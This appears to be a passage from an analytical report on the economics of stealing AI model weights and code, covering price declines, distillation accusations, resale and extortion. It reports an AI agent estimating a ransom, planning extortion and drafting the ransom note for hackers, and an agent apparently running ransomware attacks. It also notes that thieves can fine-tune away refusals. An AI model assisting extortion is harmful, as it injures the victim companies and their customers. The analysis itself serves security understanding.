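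There is also evidence against Ord's supposition. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled about every three months, even excluding models that exceed a strict cost limit. If models were improving mainly because developers spent more on each answer, the limit should have slowed this growth. The result is not conclusive, because AI may succeed more often on the cheaper tasks of any given length, which would make it look more affordable than it is.

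Ord also considers the possibility that developers spend the extra inference during training. AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, was trained this way. It played thousands of games against itself, exploring many possible continuations before each move. The developers then trained it to predict the results of that search, and repeated the process with the improved version. Ord regards the overall effects as uncertain, but this approach should make stolen weights more valuable, because whoever holds them benefits from the owner's compute-heavy search without repeating it.

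### How quickly a stolen model loses its value

Stolen weights lose value as the thief's alternatives get cheaper. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, the researchers found the cheapest model that could reach each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games at each date. They counted both the number of tokens the model used and the price per token.

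Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that in January 2025, OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents per question to score 75% on an exam in PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents per question. By then, someone who had stolen o3 would have had to run it for about 1/700 of OpenAI's original price to match Luna's price. That is probably impossible, because the stolen model still needs as much computation per token as it did originally.

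Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, notes that the leading developers' own new models keep lowering the cost of what older models could do, and sees this as a reason to worry less about competition from open-weight models. The same reasoning applies to stolen weights, because the thief effectively has an old model with a fixed design. Better software may make it slightly cheaper to run, but GPU rents rose during 2026.

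Falling prices can wipe out the gain in the earlier example. Suppose the $10 price falls in monthly steps, the stolen model still costs $3 per million to run, and the company switches to buying as soon as that is cheaper:

| How fast the price of buying falls | When the company recovers its $200,000 | Total saved before buying becomes cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | in the third month | no limit |
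| 3.23-fold a year | in the fourth month | about $383,000 over 13 months |
| 13-fold a year | never | about $196,000 over six months |

At Epoch's rate, the company loses about $4,000 on the whole enterprise, before counting the cost of the theft.

The middle row uses a slower estimate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects earlier results, which agree very little. One study found that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another. A different study found that token prices fell between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

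Epoch's 13-fold figure is an average, and costs usually fall faster at first. Pplware reports that they drop by 66% a quarter when a model first reaches a new level, compared with 32% a quarter two years later. Epoch suggests, but has not tested, that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until competitors catch up. A thief who steals the newest model would therefore save the most per token at the start, but those savings would also shrink the fastest.

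Users probably save less than Epoch's figures suggest. They don't switch to the cheapest model every month, and developers may train models to score well on popular tests, so two models with equal scores may not be equally good at paid work. A company whose work depends on a particular model might therefore get more than six months' use out of a stolen copy.

The thief also has to compare the model with what anyone can download. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, on an index that combines many tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses another index, puts the recent gap at two to three and a half months. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The private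 tests may be the better guide, because nobody can train a model on questions they haven't seen.

Estimates of how far open models trail the leading ones also disagree on the trend. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, while *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that it peaked at almost ten months in December 2024. A thief who steals a leading model on the day of its release probably has between two and ten months before a comparable model is free. If it takes two months to get the stolen model running, much of that time may already be gone.

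According to The Insider, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on several tests at launch, but trailed their newest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It also cost several times less to use than its American competitors. Moonshot promised to publish the weights 11 days after the launch. For many purposes, a stolen copy of Opus 4.8 would then have been worth little more than the free download.

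Smaller open-weight models take longer to catch up with the leading models, but they cost much less to run. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open-weight models that run on a single consumer graphics card trailed the leading models by a year or less. A thief who rents 16 H100s to run a year-old stolen model could therefore be doing work that an open-weight model can do on a good gaming PC.

### Distillation as a substitute

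A company with its own engineers and GPUs can use distillation to copy much of what a closed model can do without stealing its weights. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but the leading American companies forbid customers to use the technique to build competing models.

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling US AI models on a large scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that the six have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, over millions of exchanges, since at least late 2024. They say the companies used transfer stations and premium subscriptions shared among teams of developers,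 and that the Chinese government probably knew.

Collecting millions of exchanges with a model costs much less than training one. The Insider cites Anthropic's estimate that three companies had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through over 24,000 fake accounts. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, that would be about 16 billion tokens, which would cost $160,000 at $10 per million tokens. Even at ten times that price, the data would cost less than 1% of a $200 million training run.

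The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. The tokens themselves probably cost too little to change that figure much. The larger omission is the money the American companies had spent building models that could give such good answers.

Distillation still requires computing power. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips, including through Thailand, probably to train its models. A thief with the original weights can skip training and needs only enough GPUs to run the model.

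Nobody has published a good measure of how much ability the six companies gained from distillation. The agencies say it made the companies' development significantly faster and cheaper, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic has quantified its role in China's AI sector. Kimi K3 gives a rough upper limit on that gain. The agencies say Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. If so, distillation and Moonshot's own research together produced a model that came close to Fable 5 without matching it.

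That accusation is disputed. A researcher at Redwood found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. This fits the accusation, but a model could also pick up the habit from Claude's answers posted online. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that when the White House first made the accusation in July, researchers objected that evidence was lacking, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

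The advisory's account of DeepSeek also has a problem with dates. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after both came out. They may mean later versions, but the original R1, which made DeepSeek famous, cannot have been trained on GPT-5's outputs.

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately answer questions from the Associated Press, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’* adds that Moonshot declined to comment and that reporters could not immediately reach StepFun. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and said that companies around the world, including American ones, commonly use distillation. There is some support for the claim about American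 companies, since Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output in training, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

AI companies can make distillation less useful in ways that would not affect stolen weights. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the agencies' suggestions, including shortening the reasoning that suspected distillers receive, varying the style of the answers, and quietly sending their requests to a weaker model. If these measures work, distilled copies will fall further behind the original models, and the original weights will be worth more to a rival.

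### Uses that have no cheap substitute

Nevo emphasises that whoever has the weights escapes the developer's controls. The developer can't monitor what the thief asks, and the thief can fine-tune the model to remove its trained refusals. A criminal whom AI companies keep banning might pay well above the subscription price for a model without those controls.

An open-weight model offers the same freedom, though, so the stolen model is worth more only for jobs that the free one does badly. If a criminal could earn $20,000 a month with the free model and $100,000 with the stolen one, the advantage would be $80,000 a month, minus any difference in running costs. That advantage would disappear once an open-weight model could do the same jobs equally well.

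In Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo argues that a stolen model can remain dangerous after newer ones overtake it. If it can help someone do something terrible, it can still do so when a better model comes out a few months later. This is a good reason to protect the weights, but it concerns the harm they could do rather than their value to a thief. Once a free model can give the same help, the weights are no longer worth stealing for that purpose, though the danger to everyone else remains.

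Nevo also says that theft might give a country years of advantage in economic or strategic competition. That may be true of a country with no advanced AI industry, but the recent gaps suggest an advantage of months for China, whose companies publish many of the best open-weight models.

A thief who wants to study a particular model has no substitute for its weights. Sun and colleagues found that 872 phone apps used a model to check that the camera was looking at a live person and not a photograph, and that 81 of them shared one such model. More than 100 apps used AI models for banking or loans. Someone with a model's files can privately test ways of fooling the check as often as they like, then use what works against every app that relies on that model. If each of the 81 apps yielded $1,000 in fraudulent loans, the files would be worth up to $81,000 to the fraudster, even though a similar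 model might be free to download. That value lasts until the apps replace the model.

Rival developers could also learn from the files how large the model is and how its parts fit together, and could test which parts do what. They could distil the model, which means training their own model on its outputs, without the original developer limiting their use or deliberately altering the answers. They would also see the probabilities the model gave to all the alternatives for each word, which contain more information than the finished answer. The weights would not show them the training data or the failed experiments, so they might still have trouble building the next version.

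Stolen weights are most clearly valuable when the attacker can't buy access to the model. Engadget reports that Mythos, Anthropic's most advanced cybersecurity model, is available only to participants in Project Glasswing. Outsiders have no subscription price to compare with, so b in the earlier formula is the price of the next best model plus whatever they lose by using it instead of Mythos. Suppose Mythos would help a security company earn $150,000 a month more than any public model would. If running Mythos cost $52,600 a month more than using the public model, the company would gain about $97,000 a month. A government might value the same ability much more.

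Even this advantage shrinks if the owner starts selling the same abilities. According to Engadget, Anthropic created Fable to bring some of Mythos's abilities to the public. When Anthropic sells an ability, the thief can compare its price with the cost of running the stolen model, and has less reason to have stolen the files.

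## Why stolen weights and source code are hard to sell

The savings from a stolen model go to whoever runs it. A thief who lacks GPUs or work for the model has to sell the files to someone who has both, and that buyer may offer only a small fraction of what the model would save them.

### What thieves prefer to steal

In *Hot Products* (1999), a study for the British Home Office, the criminologist Ronald Clarke asked why thieves take some things far more often than others. The favourites tend to share six properties, whose initials spell CRAVED: they are concealable, removable, available, valuable, enjoyable and disposable, which here means easy to sell. An API key has nearly all of these properties, while a leading model's weights have few:

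| Property | API key | Weights of a leading closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Concealable | Until the owner notices the charges | Yes, if the thief uses them only in private |
| Removable | A short string of characters | Often a thousand gigabytes or more |
| Available | On many companies' computers | In a small number of guarded data centres |
| Valuable | Up to the account's spending limit | Up to hundreds of millions of dollars, but to very few users |
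| Enjoyable | With any ordinary computer | Only with one or more servers full of GPUs |
| Disposable | LLM mixers need a constant supply | No known market |

Model weights are slow to steal because the files are so large, but *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that compression can greatly reduce this obstacle.

Source code, the instructions that programmers write, is easier to steal than model weights but almost as hard to sell. An AI company's code includes the programs that train, test and run its models. Programmers keep it in project folders called repositories, often with copies on their own laptops, and hundreds of repositories may fit into a few gigabytes.

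### Few buyers, and no safe way to inspect the goods

The thief first has to find a buyer who can run the model. Many companies could afford the GPUs, but most of those that also have the engineers and enough work for a large model can get a good one legally. The remaining potential buyers are some governments, developers in countries where the leading models are not sold, and perhaps a few large criminal businesses.

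With so few potential buyers, the thief has little bargaining power. There may be only one interested buyer, who knows that the files lose value every month.

The buyer then has to decide whether the files are real. In a 1962 essay on invention, the economist Kenneth Arrow described a paradox in selling information. Buyers can't know what information is worth to them until they have seen it, but by then they already have it and no longer need to pay.

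Someone selling stolen source code can show a few files as a sample, but the buyer no longer has to pay for those files, and even genuine files don't prove that the seller has the rest. Someone selling a model's weights could show a small piece without giving much away, because it is useless by itself, but the buyer would learn little from it.

The seller could instead run the model and let the buyer ask it questions. This keeps the files secret, but it doesn't prove the seller has them. A fraudster could use a stolen API key to pass the questions to the developer's own service, as an LLM mixer does, and return the real model's answers.

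Escrow, which protects buyers of $10 login packages, works badly for stolen model weights. To test a trillion-parameter model, the middleman would have to receive the complete files and rent servers to run them, and could then keep a copy.

Stolen weights would therefore make an even worse market for lemons than resold model access. If four out of five offers were fraudulent, a buyer who would pay $100,000 for the real files should offer no more than $20,000. If Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio are right that skilled criminals avoid open markets, advertising on a public forum is itself a reason to doubt the offer.

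### Other copies

A buyer who receives genuine files still can't be sure of being the only one who has them, because the seller can't prove that there are no other copies. The seller can promise to delete the original, but loses nothing by breaking that promise unless they have a reputation to protect.

A second sale matters most to a buyer who wants an advantage over rivals. A buyer who only wants cheap answers can still run the model after others get it, but if the files appear online a week after the sale, that buyer has paid for something they could soon have downloaded for free.

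Buyers of stolen code have good reason to worry that others already hold copies. In May 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP stole thousands of internal repositories from GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store code, and offered them for sale. On 13 June another group, Lapsus$, advertised 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories to the highest private bidder, according to Daily Security Review's *Lapsus$ Lists GitHub Internal Repos for Sale, Copilot Source Included*. These repositories included the code for Copilot, GitHub's AI programming assistant. Lapsus$ may have bought the files, or the two groups may have been working together. Either way, a buyer in June could not find out how many copies were already in circulation.

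### Getting caught with a stolen model

If a company builds a public product on stolen weights, its customers, including the model's owner, can study how the model behaves. They could find signs that a supposedly new model is somebody else's by using the fingerprinting that researchers used to expose dishonest resellers. A resemblance would not prove theft, because distillation can also make one model answer like another.

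The owner can get stronger evidence by hiding a mark in the weights before any theft. Brown and colleagues compared three defences and preferred this one, which they found easy to add and reasonably hard to remove. Because the mark is in the weights, the owner would need to examine the suspect's files, perhaps through a court order. A buyer who runs the model only in private is much harder to catch by either method, although every engineer who works on it is a potential witness.

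American law makes it a crime to knowingly buy or possess a stolen trade secret. The maximum fine for an organisation is $5 million or three times the secret's value to that organisation, whichever is greater, and that value includes the research costs it avoided. A model's training cost could therefore make the fine much larger, even though it is usually a poor guide to what a buyer would pay. A company that used stolen weights to avoid a $300 million training run might face a fine of up to $900 million.

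### The most a buyer should pay

These obstacles can be combined into a ceiling on the price:

highest sensible price = U × q − L

- U is the model's use value to the buyer, calculated as in the previous section.
- q is the chance that the files are genuine and stay exclusive for as long as the buyer needs them.
- L is the legal risk: the chance of getting caught multiplied by what that would cost the buyer.

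Suppose there is a 50% chance that the files are genuine and, if they are, a 60% chance that no other copy gets out. Then q is 0.3. Suppose also that a company within reach of American courts has a 2% chance of receiving the maximum fine. For three invented buyers, the ceiling would be:

| Buyer | U | U × q | L | Highest sensible price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company that would otherwise pay for access | $220,000 | $66,000 | $100,000 | Nothing |
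| Company that would otherwise train an equal model | $300 million | $90 million | $18 million | $72 million |
| Foreign government that ignores American courts | $10 million | $3 million | $0 | $3 million |

The first company, from the previous section, could save $220,000 over six months. It should refuse the files even if they are free, because the legal risk is greater than the expected saving. The second company could pay a very large sum, but hardly any company is in its position. A company that can afford a $300 million training run also has a great deal to lose from a scandal.

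The formula slightly underestimates the value of exclusivity, since it treats a model that leaks after five months as if it had leaked on the first day. But it overestimates the price in two other ways. It leaves out lawsuits by the owner, and it gives the most a buyer could pay and still expect to break even, when a buyer with no competitors can offer much less.

Trust between buyer and seller can change the price more than the model's quality does. If the foreign government knew the thief well enough to raise q from 0.3 to 0.9, it could pay $9 million for the same files.

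### The Mistral sale

The clearest public example of an attempt to sell an AI company's internal files is from May 2026, when TeamPCP offered about 450 repositories from Mistral AI, a French developer that publishes the weights of many of its models. The group asked $25,000 for the files, which totalled roughly five gigabytes. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that the price was negotiable and that the group promised to sell to only one buyer, who could be Mistral itself. TeamPCP said it would publish the files for free if nobody bought them within a week.

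The files were source code, and there is no evidence that they included a leading model's weights. Five gigabytes would have been too small for those, since at one byte per parameter it holds only five billion parameters, and a trillion-parameter model takes up 200 times as much space. According to Clubic's *Des hackers affirment détenir 450 dépôts privés de Mistral AI*, the repositories covered running, adjusting and testing models; tools for industries such as finance, health and law; and projects for particular customers. One repository's name referred to a 2025 request for proposals involving the drug company Pfizer.

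TeamPCP did little to solve Arrow's paradox when it advertised what it said were Mistral AI repositories. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* found no samples or technical proof in the forum post, which listed repository names and pointed buyers to the group's earlier attacks. Clubic reports that, according to Mistral's spokesperson, the attackers did pass on an extract containing code for managing customers, subscriptions and billing.

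Mistral then made the offer more believable by confirming an intrusion, but it also gave buyers a reason to pay less by saying that the attackers had reached only non-critical repositories. Its security notice, *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026), says that the incident involved one developer's device and did not affect the company's wider infrastructure. Mistral had an obvious interest in playing down the loss, but a buyer couldn't check its account any more easily than TeamPCP's.

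At $25,000, each repository cost about $56. TeamPCP asked less per repository for the GitHub files, even though they could be used in more ways because so many programmers depend on the site. TechRadar's *GitHub confirms breach* gives a price of $50,000 for about 4,000 repositories, or $12.50 each, and says that the group supplied samples. Hackread gives $95,000 for 3,800, or $25 each. The prices had no clear relation to the contents, which suggests that the sellers were guessing what somebody might pay for the whole collection.

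TeamPCP, a well-known group, publicly asked $25,000 for files from a breach that Mistral had confirmed, which is less than a good engineer's annual salary. That was only the asking price, and no buyer is publicly known. It is also a poor guide to the price of Mistral's unpublished weights, because a rival could use weights almost at once, whereas code written for one company's systems may take months to adapt. TeamPCP may also have set the price low to sell quickly, or chosen a sum it thought Mistral would pay to keep the files private.

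The threat to publish also made an ordinary sale harder, because anyone who only wanted to read the code could wait a week and perhaps get it free. Only someone who needed the code immediately, or wanted to stop others from having it, had a strong reason to pay.

In mid-September 2026, a new seller offered similar files. According to Amir's *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (2026), the seller had little reputation, accepted only Monero, a cryptocurrency that hides who is paying whom, and gave buyers no way to check the files before paying. Many of the repository names matched those from May. Numerama's *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source* (2026) reports that Mistral denied a second breach.

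The new listing was probably based on the May theft, since the names match, but the seller may not have had any files. Hackread had published two dozen of the names in May, so a fraudster could have copied them and taken a buyer's money in September without having anything to sell. If the files were real, a buyer who had paid for exclusive access in May would have had it for only four months.

### When weights spread for free

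The best-known leaks of model weights involved no documented sale. In October 2022, intruders broke into the repositories of NovelAI, an American company that sells AI writing and image generation, and its image model soon appeared on file-sharing networks. The model was a modified version of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, and many people could use it because it ran on a gaming PC. But once the files were public, they had no reason to buy them from a thief.

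In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. The largest version had 65 billion parameters at two bytes each, so its files took up about 130 gigabytes and would fit on an ordinary hard drive. Meta had given the same files to many people, so anyone trying to sell a copy would have competed with every other recipient willing to share one.

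A third leak shows how a model's behaviour can reveal its origin. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "Miqu" to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. People who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's closed models. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an old Mistral model, and said that it carried a watermark. He didn't demand its removal. A company that had paid for exclusive use of Miqu would have lost its advantage when the model was uploaded, and if it had built a product on Miqu, Mistral could probably have recognised the model.

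These leaks show that one person with a copy and no interest in money is enough to destroy the resale value of stolen weights. They don't show that stolen weights never sell. Free downloads attract attention immediately and private sales leave no public trace, so most known cases would be free downloads even if some thieves had found buyers.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. NovelAI looks like an exception, since the company confirmed the breach and the leaked files included a working model. The finding makes more sense if it covers only the large general-purpose models that the report mainly discusses. The LLaMA and Miqu files apparently came from people who had received them legitimately, so nobody had to break into the developers' systems.

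The 2026 breaches at AI companies have not clearly changed that record. The attacks that reached Mistral also compromised the devices of two OpenAI employees. Those employees had access to a limited set of OpenAI's source-code repositories, according to the Russian technology site CNews. Neither company has confirmed losing weights, and no public case since December 2025 has clearly involved the theft of a leading closed model.

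### Thieves who already have a user

Some other kinds of stolen technology have established buyers. The US State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) concerns Operation Zero, a Russian company that openly resells techniques for exploiting software flaws that nobody has yet fixed. Its customers include the Russian government. Between 2022 and 2025 Peter Williams, an Australian, stole eight such techniques from his employer, an American defence contractor, and sold them to Operation Zero.

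Such techniques have the same problems of inspection and exclusivity as weights, but an established broker can reduce both problems. The broker has experts who can quickly test a technique on their own computers, knows which governments will pay, and needs a good reputation with buyers and sellers to keep trading. Brokers often pay in instalments that stop if the flaw becomes public, which gives the seller a reason to keep quiet. No similar broker is known to deal in model weights.

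A thief who plans to use the stolen material in their own business also doesn't need to find a buyer. Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, copied confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers. The secrets listed in Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) cover the chips, the networking equipment and the software that makes thousands of chips work together, but not model weights. Prosecutors eventually alleged that Ding had uploaded more than 1,000 files to a personal account.

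Ding began copying the files on 21 May 2022 and by around June was discussing a job as chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese company, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The formal offer came several months after the copying began. Ding had a likely use for the files almost from the start, though the timing doesn't suggest that a buyer had ordered them in advance. In 2023 Ding founded a second company, Zhisuan, to build systems for training large models. One of its documents mentioned experience with Google's platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

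Ding didn't have to prove to a stranger that the files were genuine, or persuade anyone that no other copies existed. He could profit through a salary, shares and investment instead of selling the files. According to the original indictment, Rongshu had offered him 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800. That is almost $178,000 a year, seven times what TeamPCP asked for Mistral's code. But Rongshu may have been paying mostly for Ding's skills, which it could have hired without any stolen files.

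In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. In his ruling, he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

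On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less one day in prison for the trade-secret thefts and ordered more than $189,000 in restitution. The judge considered the standard range of zero to six months too low. Ding is appealing the conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges.

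The consequences have also reached a company accused of financing the business. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that in October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three linked companies. It says MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan its first funding in return for a share of the company. MiraclePlus denies having invested, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, which adds that the sanctions may freeze American assets and restrict banking. Investors who worry about such penalties will put less money into a company that uses stolen technology, even if they never handle the files themselves.

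## Making the victim pay

A thief who can't sell a company's files can still demand money from the company. The company already knows what the files are and what they cost to make, so Arrow's paradox doesn't arise. It only has to check that the thief has them, which is easy. In June 2026 a group called FulcrumSec demanded money from the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk. The group said the company's representatives asked to see specific files that only Novo Nordisk would know about, according to The Straits Times' *Hacking group claims major hack of Novo Nordisk*.

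The owner also doesn't need spare GPUs or engineers to benefit from the deal, because it is paying to avoid a loss rather than to gain a model. That loss can be much larger than what the files are worth to any outsider. But extortion has its own trust problem, because the owner pays now for the criminals' promise to do something, or not to do something, later.

### The highest payment that makes sense

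A victim who cares only about money should pay no more than this:

highest sensible payment = avoidable loss × chance that paying prevents it

The avoidable loss excludes harm that has already happened or will happen whether or not the victim pays, such as the cost of investigating the break-in. The chance is how much paying reduces the probability of the remaining harm. Suppose a company would lose $1 million if criminals published some of its files. If they are 90% likely to publish when the company refuses to pay and 40% likely when it pays, paying lowers the probability of publication by 50 percentage points, so the company should pay at most $500,000.

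Lack of cash, legal restrictions and company policy can each lower that limit. In the United States, a company can break sanctions law by paying a blacklisted gang, even if it didn't know who the attackers were. Florida and North Carolina forbid public bodies to pay ransoms. Some companies refuse on principle or to avoid a reputation for paying.

For the attacker, the extortion value is:

E = demand × chance that the victim pays it

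Extortion adds to the costs in the earlier formula, because someone has to store the stolen files and negotiate, sometimes for weeks.

A higher demand brings in more money if the victim agrees, but makes a refusal or a low offer more likely. Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright (2019), in *To Pay or Not*, study this choice with a model of kidnapping by the economist Reinhard Selten. The criminals in the model usually accept whatever the victim offers, but a low offer may make them angry enough to destroy the files and take nothing:

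chance of destruction = a × (1 − offer ÷ demand)

Here a is the chance, between 0 and 1, that the criminals lose their temper and destroy the files if the victim offers nothing. The files are safe if the victim offers the full demand. If the files are worth W to the victim, the most the criminals can demand and still receive in full is W × a ÷ (1 + a).

If W is $600,000 and a is 0.5, that comes to $200,000. If the criminals asked for $300,000 instead, the victim's best reply would be to offer $150,000 and accept a 25% chance of losing the files, so the criminals would collect only $112,500 on average. Even the criminals most prone to anger, with a equal to 1, can't get more than half of what the files are worth, and criminals who never carry out a threat get nothing. A gang that expects to attack many companies therefore has a reason to punish those that refuse, even when it earns nothing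 from doing so.

### How criminals choose the sum

Stolen financial records can show criminals how much a victim could afford to pay, even though they rarely know how much it would lose. In November 2026 Arutz Sheva, citing Israel's Channel 12, reported that Russian hackers had taken about half a million files from a large Israeli company, including financial reports and bank details. They gave the files to an AI agent and asked how much the company could pay to prevent publication. The agent suggested about $500,000, helped plan the extortion and drafted the ransom note.

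The hackers had read the company's accounts, so it could hardly claim that it couldn't afford to pay. Its representative replied that a manager would never approve a sum close to the demand, and that the company's experts put the cost of such an attack at $60,000 to $80,000. The agent took this as a sign that the company was willing to negotiate, and advised the hackers to present the payment as insurance against the damage from publication rather than as a fine. Arutz Sheva does not report whether the company paid.

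The agent's $500,000 was an estimate of the cash limit, while the company pointed to the cost of similar attacks. Neither figure measures how much the company would save by keeping these particular files from being published. The hackers might still have done better to demand the smaller sum. If the company had a 10% chance of paying $500,000 and an 80% chance of paying $70,000, the larger demand would bring them $50,000 on average and the smaller one $56,000.

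FulcrumSec also uses AI to justify its demands. *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations* (Uren, 2026) reports that the group used a team of AI agents to analyse the private models it took from Novo Nordisk. The group concluded that the stolen data could save competitors three to five years of development, and demanded $25 million. That estimate doesn't measure Novo Nordisk's loss, because a rival might save years of research without taking many of the company's sales, especially where patents protect its drugs.

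Analysing stolen files costs the criminals little, and they may not pay for it themselves. FulcrumSec claimed that after breaking into the technology company Avnet, it used the company's OpenAI key to pay for summaries of the stolen data.

Negotiation doesn't always bring the ransom down. Help Net Security's *Enterprise ransom demands nearly double with median hitting $2 million* (2026) describes a survey of large organisations by the security company Sophos. Among those that disclosed both the first demand and what they paid, just over half paid less than demanded, but one in five paid more.

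### How many victims pay

Most extortion victims now refuse to pay. The most detailed figures come from Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to attacks and negotiate, and its owner Veeam, which sells backup software. Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) reports that 19% of the victims Coveware worked with paid in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest rate on record. When criminals had only copied data, without encrypting (scrambling) the victim's files, 15% paid. Both rates rose slightly in the third quarter, according to Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026).

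| Source | Victims covered | Period | Share that paid | Median payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veeam and Coveware | All Coveware cases | Second quarter of 2026 | 19% | $150,000 |
| Veeam | Coveware cases of data theft alone | Second quarter of 2026 | 15% | Not given |
| Coveware | All Coveware cases | Third quarter of 2026 | Just over 20% | $400,000 |
| Sophos | Surveyed organisations; the share covers those with encrypted data | 2026 survey | 48% | $769,000 |
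| Chainalysis | Ransomware victims worldwide | 2025 | 28% | $59,556 |

The Sophos row comes from the company's *State of Ransomware 2026*. The Record reports the share Chainalysis found, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* gives the median.

These sources disagree partly because they count different victims. Sophos's 48% excludes everyone whose files the attackers only copied. Coveware counts both kinds of attack, and its clients have advisers who normally advise them not to pay. Chainalysis traces cryptocurrency payments, so its data probably include many small ransoms from victims who never hired a negotiator, which would explain its low median.

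Veeam gives no separate payment rate for encryption, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. In the second quarter, 42% of Coveware's cases reached the stage where attackers encrypted files or disrupted services. If the other 58% involved only data theft and 15% of those victims paid, then about 25% of the victims of encryption or disruption must have paid, since the overall rate was 19%.

One quarter's median is also a poor guide to the usual payment. In Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), the median fell by half in the second quarter and rose by 167% in the third. The average rose to almost $1.9 million in the second quarter because of a few very large payments, many of them by law firms that wanted to keep clients' records private, then fell to just over $1 million in the third.

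Victims have become much less willing to pay for silence. Clop, a ransomware gang, has run five campaigns, each using a flaw in one widely used business program to copy data from many companies at once. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that close to 25% of victims paid in the first campaign, in early 2021. The share was close to 20% in March 2023 and about 2.5% a few months later. Coveware recorded no payments in the 2024 campaign.

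Some of those victims could work out for themselves what Clop had taken, and some of the data wasn't very sensitive. Neither explanation fits the fifth campaign, in 2025, when the data was often sensitive and the victims usually couldn't tell what was missing. Hardly any of them even replied. Coveware attributes this to companies having learned how little a payment achieves. A company that pays still has to notify regulators and the people affected, and can still face lawsuits.

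Experts disagree about whether criminals should return to encryption. Coveware expects some gangs to do so because it considers encryption the stronger way to pressure victims. Uren argues that better backups have made encryption more expensive for criminals without making victims more likely to pay. Coveware's *Patch management goes from hard to ludicrous in the agentic AI era* (2026) supports the company's view, finding that a disproportionate share of payments in its casework still went to groups that encrypt. This doesn't prove encryption is more profitable, because copying data takes less work per victim.

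### Destroying a model

Some ransomware encrypts the victim's files, which effectively destroys them unless the criminals provide the key. A trained model is an attractive target because a few files may hold months of work. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) describes ENCFORGE, a program that Sysdig's researchers found in July 2026. It looks for about 180 types of file, including the usual formats for model weights, training data and the indexes that AI systems use to search documents.

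Sysdig calls the attacker JADEPUFFER and believes an AI agent carries out its attacks with little human help. ENCFORGE can't copy data out of the victim's network, so the attacker can't threaten to publish or sell the model. The ransom note gives the victim seven days to make contact before the key disappears for good.

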